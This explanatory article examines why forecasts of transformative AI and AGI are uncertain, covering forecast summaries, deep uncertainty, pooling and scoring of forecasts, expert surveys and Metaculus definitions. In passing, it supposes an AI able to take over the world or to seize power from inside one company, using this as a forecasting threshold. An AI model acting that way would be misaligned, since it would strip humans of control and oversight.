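# Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis in Forecasts of Transformative AI

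## What makes transformative AI hard to forecast?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Many forecasters aim at a related target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive or economically valuable work. The exact definition varies between sources, and the forecast dates vary with it. Forecasters survey AI researchers, run prediction markets, extrapolate the computing power that goes into AI systems, and write detailed scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes positions that range from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later.

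Part of that range comes from people answering different questions. The rest comes from features of transformative AI that make it hard to predict, even for a careful forecaster.

### What a forecast claims

A complete forecast is a curve that gives, for every future date, the probability that AI will have crossed a stated threshold by then. The single dates people quote are summaries of this curve. Different summaries give different dates because the curve is usually lopsided. Transformative AI cannot arrive before today, but it could take a very long time.

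Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 believes that the wait for transformative AI follows a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve), with a median *m* of 10 years and a spread σ of 0.8. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Summary | Meaning | Formula | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely moment | m × e^(−σ²) | 5.3 | Spring 2032 |
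| Median | Arrival is as likely before as after | m | 10 | Start of 2037 |
| Mean | The average over all possible waits | m × e^(σ²/2) | 13.8 | Autumn 2040 |
| 80% interval | From the 10th percentile to the 90th | m × e^(±1.28σ) | 3.6 to 27.9 | Summer 2030 to late 2054 |

Every row describes the same belief, but someone who hears "most likely in 2032" and "on average in 2040" could easily think that two forecasters disagree. The mode is the easiest to misread. In this example, there is only a 21% chance that transformative AI arrives by the modal date, and about a 7% chance that it arrives in the twelve months around that date. The mean is not finite if the forecaster allows even a small chance that transformative AI never comes. The median is still finite in that case, as long as the chance of arrival is above one half. The 80% interval leaves a one-in-five chance that the truth lies outside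 it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicts AGI arriving in 2027. Nine months later its authors released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had postponed his date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old mode, or most likely date, with a different kind of number, the date that the new model produces when every parameter takes its median value. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

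The date a model gives when every parameter is set to its median can differ from the median of its forecast. For example, suppose two stages of development must happen one after the other, each with a constant chance per month of finishing and a median length of five years. The two medians add up to ten years, but the median of the total is about twelve, because a stage can finish at most five years earlier than its median but can run decades past it.

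### Uncertainty in parameters, structure and concepts

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values to put into a given model. Some timeline models use the computing power of the human brain as a yardstick for what AI will need, and Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of that power span orders of magnitude. The effect on the forecast date depends on how fast the computing power used in training grows. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it grows four- or fivefold each year. At that rate, a requirement a thousand times larger delays arrival by four to five years. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the delay is ten years.

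Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether a model has the right form or includes the right causes. For example, the AI Futures Project model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the broader economy. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that these omissions made AI progress too slow in the model's later stages, so he set his own median for AGI a year and a half earlier than the model's. Better estimates of the model's existing parameters could not have corrected this, because none of them represents the missing causes.

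A good track record only partly protects forecasters from relying on a flawed model. The textbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau et al., 2019) describes the testimony of Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, after the 2008 financial crash. Greenspan said he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, after 40 years of what he had taken for strong evidence in its favour.

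Conceptual uncertainty means not knowing whether the category in the forecast is well defined, or is the right one to use. AGI is the standard example. AI abilities have grown unevenly, so a system may write expert-level code but fail at elementary physical reasoning. If they stay uneven, progress from present systems to AGI can't be measured on a single scale. A system that beats humans in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain. Sarma and colleagues concede that AGI defined as expert performance at *every* task remains a coherent concept however uneven the progress. But that definition gives little help in judging how far along we are.

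Modellers commonly produce a published interval with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each parameter at random from a plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting dates reflects uncertainty about the parameters. It leaves out the possibility that the equations are wrong or that the threshold makes little sense, unless the modellers build several rival models or widen the result by hand. Lifland widened his forecast by hand in April 2025. Two variants of his group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an earlier milestone than AGI, but he put his own median at 2030, partly because the framework might be poor or might miss important factors. This was reasonable, but the size of the adjustment rests on his judgement alone.

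### Deep uncertainty

Economists have long separated dangers with calculable odds from those without. Frank Knight drew the line in 1921, calling the calculable part "risk" and the remainder "uncertainty". Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, gave a more detailed definition. They took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy. It exists, on their account, when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

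1. the appropriate models of how the variables in a system interact;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

An analyst who feels sure of her model can still face deep uncertainty because of disagreement alone, if the other people who must consent to the decision reject the model. The definition also covers more than forecasting, because its last item concerns values. A government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same AGI forecast and still weigh the security risks against the gains from innovation differently.

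Transformative AI is hard to forecast because researchers disagree about whether scaling up current AI systems will be enough to produce it. Even when they use the same forecasting model, they put very different numbers into it. They also disagree about how good or bad the result would be.

Marchau et al. place deep uncertainty on a scale. Complete certainty lies at one end and total ignorance at the other, with these levels between:

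| Level | The future | Model of the system | Outcomes | Weights that people give the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear enough | One, deterministic | A point estimate | One set |
| 2 | Alternatives with probabilities | One, probabilistic | A confidence interval | Several sets with probabilities |
| 3 | A few plausible futures | A few | A limited range | A limited range |
| 4a (deep) | Many plausible futures | Many | A wide range | A wide range |
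| 4b (deep) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Mail delivery is an everyday example of Level 1 uncertainty, and choosing a supermarket queue is an example of Level 2. Keeping an umbrella in the car in case of rain is a response to Level 3. At Level 4a, analysts can bound the future by listing many possibilities, but they struggle to choose models or probabilities. At Level 4b, they know only that they do not know, and must expect events that nothing in the past suggested.

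A timeline with a median and an 80% interval has the form of a Level 2 answer, but the knowledge behind it looks more like Level 4a, with some 4b mixed in, since the decisive method may not have been invented yet. A person can always attach probabilities to her beliefs, as many forecasters would point out, but such a probability has less authority than one based on an agreed model and a long run of data.

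### Weather, elections and AI

Some forecasters predict other complicated systems well. A meteorologist who forecasts a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After hundreds of such forecasts, she can check whether she is well calibrated, meaning that it rained about 70% of the time. Elections are less frequent, but forecasters know the date and the candidates, can learn from polls and past elections, and get an official count at the end.

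Transformative AI has no earlier instances, so forecasters have no base rate to start from. Its arrival would also be a poor test of their forecasts. An arrival in 2031 would refute neither the forecast in the example above, which had a median of 2037 and an interval beginning in 2030, nor a rival forecast with a median of 2030.

The record of past predictions is mostly discouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, cited by Sarma and colleagues, analysed 95 predictions of AI timelines and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Most of the 95 were informal remarks about vague targets, so the result is weaker evidence against modern forecasts with explicit definitions. Modern forecasters have a record on short-range questions, but someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still be a bad judge of when AGI will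 arrive, and nobody has the data to show how far the first skill carries over to the second. Lifland reported in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics test and a test of expert knowledge, and he moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. Moving to an earlier date makes sense after such a surprise, but no record exists that could show whether the right shift was two years, ten or twenty.

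AI systems also outgrow the tests used to measure them. MMLU, the test of expert knowledge that surprised Lifland, dates from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and the leading models' scores then clustered so tightly in the high 80s that the test was of little use for comparing them. AI forecasters therefore have to splice together results from a series of short-lived tests or find a measure with a longer range, whereas meteorologists can compare this year's temperatures with those of a century ago.

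One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

Finally, forecasts of AGI, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome they predict. A forecast that AGI is near can hasten it by drawing money and talent into the field, or delay it by alarming a government into slowing the work. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law as a precedent. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would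 fall behind if it did not keep pace. This feedback also makes forecasts hard to grade. If a warning leads to restrictions and AGI does not arrive in the predicted year, it may be unclear whether the forecast was wrong or the restrictions delayed AGI.

### False precision and false comfort

People commonly make two errors in response to this uncertainty. One is false precision, stating a result more exactly than the evidence allows. The other is inferring from "we do not know when" that "we need not act". The philosopher Toby Ord lists versions of both among the mistakes people make about timelines in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin.

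Forecasts often acquire false precision after the forecaster has finished. A median of December 2030 is a harmless summary when reported with its interval, but if a headline writer drops the interval, readers take the date as a firm prediction. Planners can make the same mistake, and Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a best guess may prove brittle when the future brings surprises. They also observe that a long history of failed forecasts encourages a general belief that there is no point in thinking about the distant future at all, so an exact date can do further damage when it passes without the predicted event.

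In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord accepts that there is not enough evidence to pin down when transformative AI will arrive, but argues that planning need not wait until there is. Carrying on unprepared is a bet that transformative AI will come late, not a neutral choice, and ignorance of the date does not support that bet.

In the invented forecast from earlier, with a median of 10 years and a spread of 0.8, the chance of arrival within three years is about 7%. If the forecaster becomes less sure, keeping the median at 10 years but raising the spread to 1.2, that chance rises to about 16%, and the chance of a wait longer than thirty years rises from 8% to 18%. Someone who knows less should, other things equal, take both early and late arrival more seriously. Ord, for example, told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI is 2038 and that he cannot rule out arrival within nine months.

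People have also acted well on long-range problems without a predicted date for the outcome. The United States and its allies set out to contain the Soviet Union until it collapsed from its own contradictions, which took about 40 years. Lempert and colleagues count containment as a success of long-term planning, though they also credit luck and note that the policy brought the world close to nuclear war.

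It is also a mistake to conclude that a particular measure is necessary just because transformative AI might come soon. A 7% or 16% chance within three years does not justify any particular law or expense without an estimate of what it would cost and how much harm it would avert. For some cheap precautions, the decision may be the same under almost any plausible forecast. For expensive ones, it may depend on the disputed probabilities, and would then require methods that do not assume agreement on the odds.

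## How wide should the error bars be?

Ord thinks most people should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines, with serious probability both on the next few years and on dates decades away, instead of taking a side in the usual debate over whether timelines are short or long. He gives two arguments for this.

One argument for wide error bars is that informed forecasters disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI systems comparable to a country of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forecasters on both sides have moved to earlier dates as AI improved, so neither side is ignoring the evidence. Anyone who adopts a narrow range around either date must think it very unlikely that equally informed people on the other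 side see the matter more clearly. Ord objects that, between equals, the other side sees it more clearly half the time.

Ord's other argument is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but Ord reports that in early 2026 he had a very spread-out forecast for when an AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

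Ord's own forecast has a similar shape, but its median is 2038 and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He suspects that some apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. For example, someone who says that AI could transform the world within a few years and someone who replies that it will more likely take ten or twenty are both right on Ord's distribution.

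The argument from disagreement is strongest for someone with no good reason to trust one side over the other. A researcher with strong private evidence, such as from inside an AI company, could reasonably give a narrower range. Some of the disagreement also comes from people forecasting different things, as Amodei and Erdil do. But forecasts from different methods vary about as much as forecasts from different people. In Epoch AI's review of older forecasts of transformative or general AI, the median was 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety, 2052 for Ajeya Cotra's model based on biological brains, and after 2100 for Tom Davidson's outside-view model of AI research.

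### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

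- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

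The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century, so it should not be quoted as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s and the 90th percentile after 2100. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, which may not describe any single expert. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, and their agreement might lag behind the arrival of AGI. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report that had misframed the answers to a question of this type.

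Forecasts from the AI Futures Project are much earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave medians for an "automated coder", an AI so good that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Since January, their medians for AI that matches top experts had moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts them at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

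In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project website quotes Kokotajlo's August median for top-expert AI as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he gave a consistent median, the end of 2028, for the full automation of AI research and development. The group has since published a later update. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with that update and puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

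The widths of these forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters report different ranges. The panel's range of 2039 to 2065 covers only the middle half of the probability, so it will look too precise beside an 80% interval. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) had to use guesses for some 80% intervals to put several researchers on one chart.

### Pooling forecasts

Suppose Alice gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045. Bob gives 10% and 50%. The simplest way to build a pooled forecast is to average their probabilities for each date. If *A(t)* and *B(t)* are their probabilities of arrival by date *t*, and Alice gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, then:

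Pool(*t*) = *w* × *A(t)* + (1 − *w*) × *B(t)*

Statisticians call this a linear pool. With equal weights, it gives 30% by 2030 and 70% by 2045. Here is the same result divided into periods:

| | By the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2045 | After 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Bob | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Equal pool | 30% | 40% | 30% |

An analyst could instead average their medians. Alice's is the end of 2030 and Bob's is the end of 2045, so the average is the end of June 2038. The analyst would get the same answer if Alice and Bob were both certain of that date. The average doesn't show their disagreement or the 30% chance of arrival by 2030, which a planner would want to know about.

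Pooling forecasts widens the error bars by a predictable amount. With equal weights, the pool's variance (the square of its standard deviation) equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. If the same were true of the variance of AGI dates, the pool's standard deviation would be √2 times that of a typical expert, so a typical expert who fully accounted for her colleagues' disagreement would widen her error bars by about 40%. But the half-and-half result covers all the panel's questions together, and the split for AGI dates could be different.

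If you can't tell whom to trust, you have a good mathematical reason to pool. The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, Alice scores 0.25 and Bob scores 0.81, for an average of 0.53, while the pool scores 0.49. If it doesn't arrive by then, Alice scores 0.25 and Bob scores 0.01, for an average of 0.13, while the pool scores 0.09. The pool beats the average by 0.04 in both cases, so pooling does better on average than picking Alice or Bob at random, which supports Ord's argument from disagreement. You would do better still by following whichever of them turns out to be right, if you could tell in advance.

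Giving Alice's forecast three times the weight of Bob's raises the chance of arrival by 2030 to 40%, while doing the reverse lowers it to 20%. Equal weights can also be unfair, because some forecasters rely on each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, and Lifland and colleagues say that Kokotajlo set one of its inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. Treating their forecasts as independent would give their shared assumptions too much weight.

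Pools can also be too wide. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or about 94%, but a linear pool stays at 80%. This is probably a smaller problem for AI timelines than for many other subjects, because AI forecasters mostly look at the same benchmarks and read each other's work.

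### When wider is worse

A forecaster who says that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2500 is very unlikely to be wrong, but her forecast is almost useless. A good scoring method therefore has to penalise error bars that are too wide as well as too narrow. The Brier score is what statisticians call a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she actually believes.

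For an 80% interval, a standard proper rule gives one penalty point for each year of the interval's width, plus ten points for each year by which the outcome misses the interval. Suppose one forecaster gives 2028 to 2034 and another gives 2027 to 2057:

| Arrival | Penalty for 2028–2034 | Penalty for 2027–2057 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 6 | 30 |
| 2036 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 30 |
| 2045 | 6 + 110 = 116 | 30 |

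The narrow interval does better even when it misses by two years. It does worse once it misses by more than 2.4 years.

The ten-point penalty makes the rule proper. If a forecaster moves the late end of her interval one year later, she adds one point to her penalty for certain but avoids ten points if arrival comes after the new end. She should therefore keep moving it later until she thinks the chance of arrival after that end is one in ten, which puts it at her 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the early end at her 10th percentile.

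Ord's and Kokotajlo's error bars are almost equally wide if the rule is applied to the logarithm of the wait, which measures errors as ratios. Ord describes Kokotajlo's interval as roughly 1 to 25 years away, so its late end is 25 times as far away as its early end. For Ord's own interval, the ratio is 33. Measured in years, Ord's interval is 97 years wide and Kokotajlo's is 24, so Ord's receives a much larger penalty for width, but most of that difference arises because Ord expects a longer wait.

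The three forecasters behind the August update used the same model but disagreed about how much to trust it. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035, were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, going from 70% to 60% adds 0.07 if the automated coder arrives by January 2030 and subtracts 0.13 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the expected score if the true chance is below 65%. Lifland also pushed his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

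Halstead's adjustment seems more sensible than that of Kokotajlo, who instead became slightly more confident because three methods of estimating the date gave him similar answers. Their agreement would be good evidence if the methods had independent errors, but he chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

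### How accurate have forecasters been?

Few studies have graded long-range forecasts, because doing so takes decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) graded forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, and nobody knows whether forecasting it is more like forecasting nuclear proliferation, where expertise helped, or borders, where it didn't.

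Short-range AI forecasts are easier to check, and recent ones have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026 on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the predicted gain with more than seven months of the year left.

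Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitics, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he also underestimated it.

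These results don't show that forecasters' error bars were too narrow. You need many questions to judge whether 80% intervals are well calibrated. Even with many questions, one unusually fast year for AI can push dozens of benchmarks above their forecasts together, so those misses may be little more evidence than a single miss. When the misses all come from faster progress than forecast, the natural correction is to move the whole forecast earlier. Widening it in both directions would also add probability to late dates, which the misses don't support.

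There is also evidence against moving it too far. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, which is messier than a test. In OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, he found that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. A forecaster could underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still expect AI to transform the economy sooner than it will.

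Forecasters' past revisions also help show how wide their error bars should have been. AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020, though the first two medians are guesses based on other probabilities he had given. Lifland's forecasts are easier to compare. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. By January 2026 his median for AGI, a similar milestone, was the start of 2035, roughly the 10th percentile of his old forecast. An 80% interval of 2045 to 2075 would have sounded cautious in 2021, but his later median would have fallen ten years before it began.

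## How much does the answer depend on the definition?

Lifland's old and new forecasts were comparable because the two milestones were similar. The milestones in many published forecasts differ more, so their dates may be answers to different questions. Surveys of AI researchers give the best evidence of how much this matters, because the surveyors have asked similar people about similar milestones in different words.

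### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions, so a large difference between two groups' answers probably comes from the question rather than the people.

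Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged each group's curves with equal weights. This gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

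These dates are 69 years apart, and they also seem to be in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. The same thing happened in all four surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
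| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put the automation of every occupation 122 years away. The last row comes from AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Its medians appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Respondents answered in December 2024, so the newest figures were more than 18 months old when they came out. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

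Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The question about occupations also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date.

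Respondents may also have taken the question about occupations to be about adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues seem to have misread it this way in their review, where they write that the estimate for occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, and a busy respondent could have done the same.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that set a lower bar. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey, which required every task. The comparison is rough because the samples differed. Still, the much lower bar seems to have barely changed researchers' forecasts, though it should have brought the date forward. The word "occupation" seems to have changed them a lot, though it should have made little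 difference. Many researchers may have been answering a vaguer question, such as when AI will be as good as people.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

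This difference of 17 years is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. It is also larger than the effect of where respondents studied, since those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to manage every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. But even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, so the trend toward earlier dates holds under either format. The surveys are therefore better evidence of this shift in researchers' expectations than of any particular date.

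The answer also depends on how analysts process the survey responses. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that they must choose which curve to fit to each response and how to combine the curves. He preferred to give the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight and to report the median expert. In the 2023 data, that expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%. A news report could accurately cite either "50% by 2047" or "20% by 2048" from the same survey.

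A forecast can also be reported as the answer to a different question from the one experts were asked, as happened with the result that the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. An expert could be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and also be sure that those who choose it will be wrong.

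### Metaculus's two thresholds

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, avoids some of this vagueness by listing tests that an AI system must pass. Its two well-known questions about AGI both require a single unified system to pass every test. The tests include a Turing test, in which human judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
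|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a set of pronoun puzzles, and a 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
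| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car, and solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Median in late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The requirement to assemble a model car probably explains much of the four-year gap between the medians. Leading models had nearly reached the MMLU standard by 2024, but assembling the car requires robotics. A company could therefore automate most office work with AI that doesn't meet the definition of general AI.

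The easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has a different problem. Its tests looked like reasonable signs of general ability when it was written. The median forecast was October 2027 in a copy from October 2025, but by July 2026 it had slipped by ten months, although AI had improved a great deal in between. One likely reason is that the criteria include conditions that AI companies have little reason to meet, such as a limit of ten SAT exams in the training data, which a model trained on much of the internet has probably exceeded. The question can resolve through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, so the date partly depends on whether anyone runs the tests.

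Metaculus previously titled the same question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The change from "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general" shows that the label can shift to a different level of generality while the tests stay the same.

The forecast for the harder question has been more stable. Longterm Wiki records a March 2026 median of September 2032, one month earlier than the July figure. Manifold, another forecasting site, copied the question's criteria for *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and an undated version of that page shows 2036. Manifold's date is a mean rather than a median, which may explain some of the difference.

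### Laboratory, workplace and society

Sarma and colleagues divide the targets of forecasts into three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation.

A capability can exist before anyone uses it. For the narrower tasks in its 2023 survey, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to build a system that does it and succeed within a year, so a milestone can be met before the system exists.

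Deployment means that people use AI in ordinary work. Portfolio reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. An expert could make that forecast and also expect a laboratory to have AGI by 2030. The panel's definition of AGI falls somewhere between capability and deployment because it includes conditions on availability and cost.

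Ord is trying to forecast when AI will have changed society. His forecast uses two thresholds, the power to take over the world and a doubled rate of progress, and he gives a third example, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this kind of threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached, and events will probably disrupt any that are still unfinished.

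The stages need not happen in order. A takeover, unlike mass unemployment, might not require wide deployment. An AI system that could seize power from inside one company would cross Ord's threshold even if most businesses had not yet bought it. A planner who expects late transformation because adoption is slow is therefore also assuming that the important effects all pass through the ordinary economy.

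Different targets explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and Ord notes that their medians were still very different.

### Is AGI a useful concept?

Definitions would matter less if AI improved evenly. Suppose two hypothetical systems are each tested on 20 equally important tasks, with human level set at 100. System A scores 100 on 19 tasks and 0 on the other, while System B scores 90 on all 20.

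| Definition of AGI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human level on every task | No | No |
| Human level on more than 90% of tasks | Yes | No |
| An average score of at least 90 | Yes | Yes |
| No score below 80 | No | Yes |

All four definitions sound like reasonable versions of "about as good as a human". They give different results for System A because its performance is uneven, and for System B because only some of them allow a small shortfall everywhere.

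Ord thinks the concept of AGI remains useful despite this sort of ambiguity. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the ground can see it clearly and sensibly pack ropes for the poor visibility. As the mist thickens around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it, but they can all agree later that they are above it. He thinks AI may have reached the mist. *Nature* published a piece in February 2026 arguing that current systems already count as AGI. Ord would apply a stricter standard but accepts that the matter is debatable.

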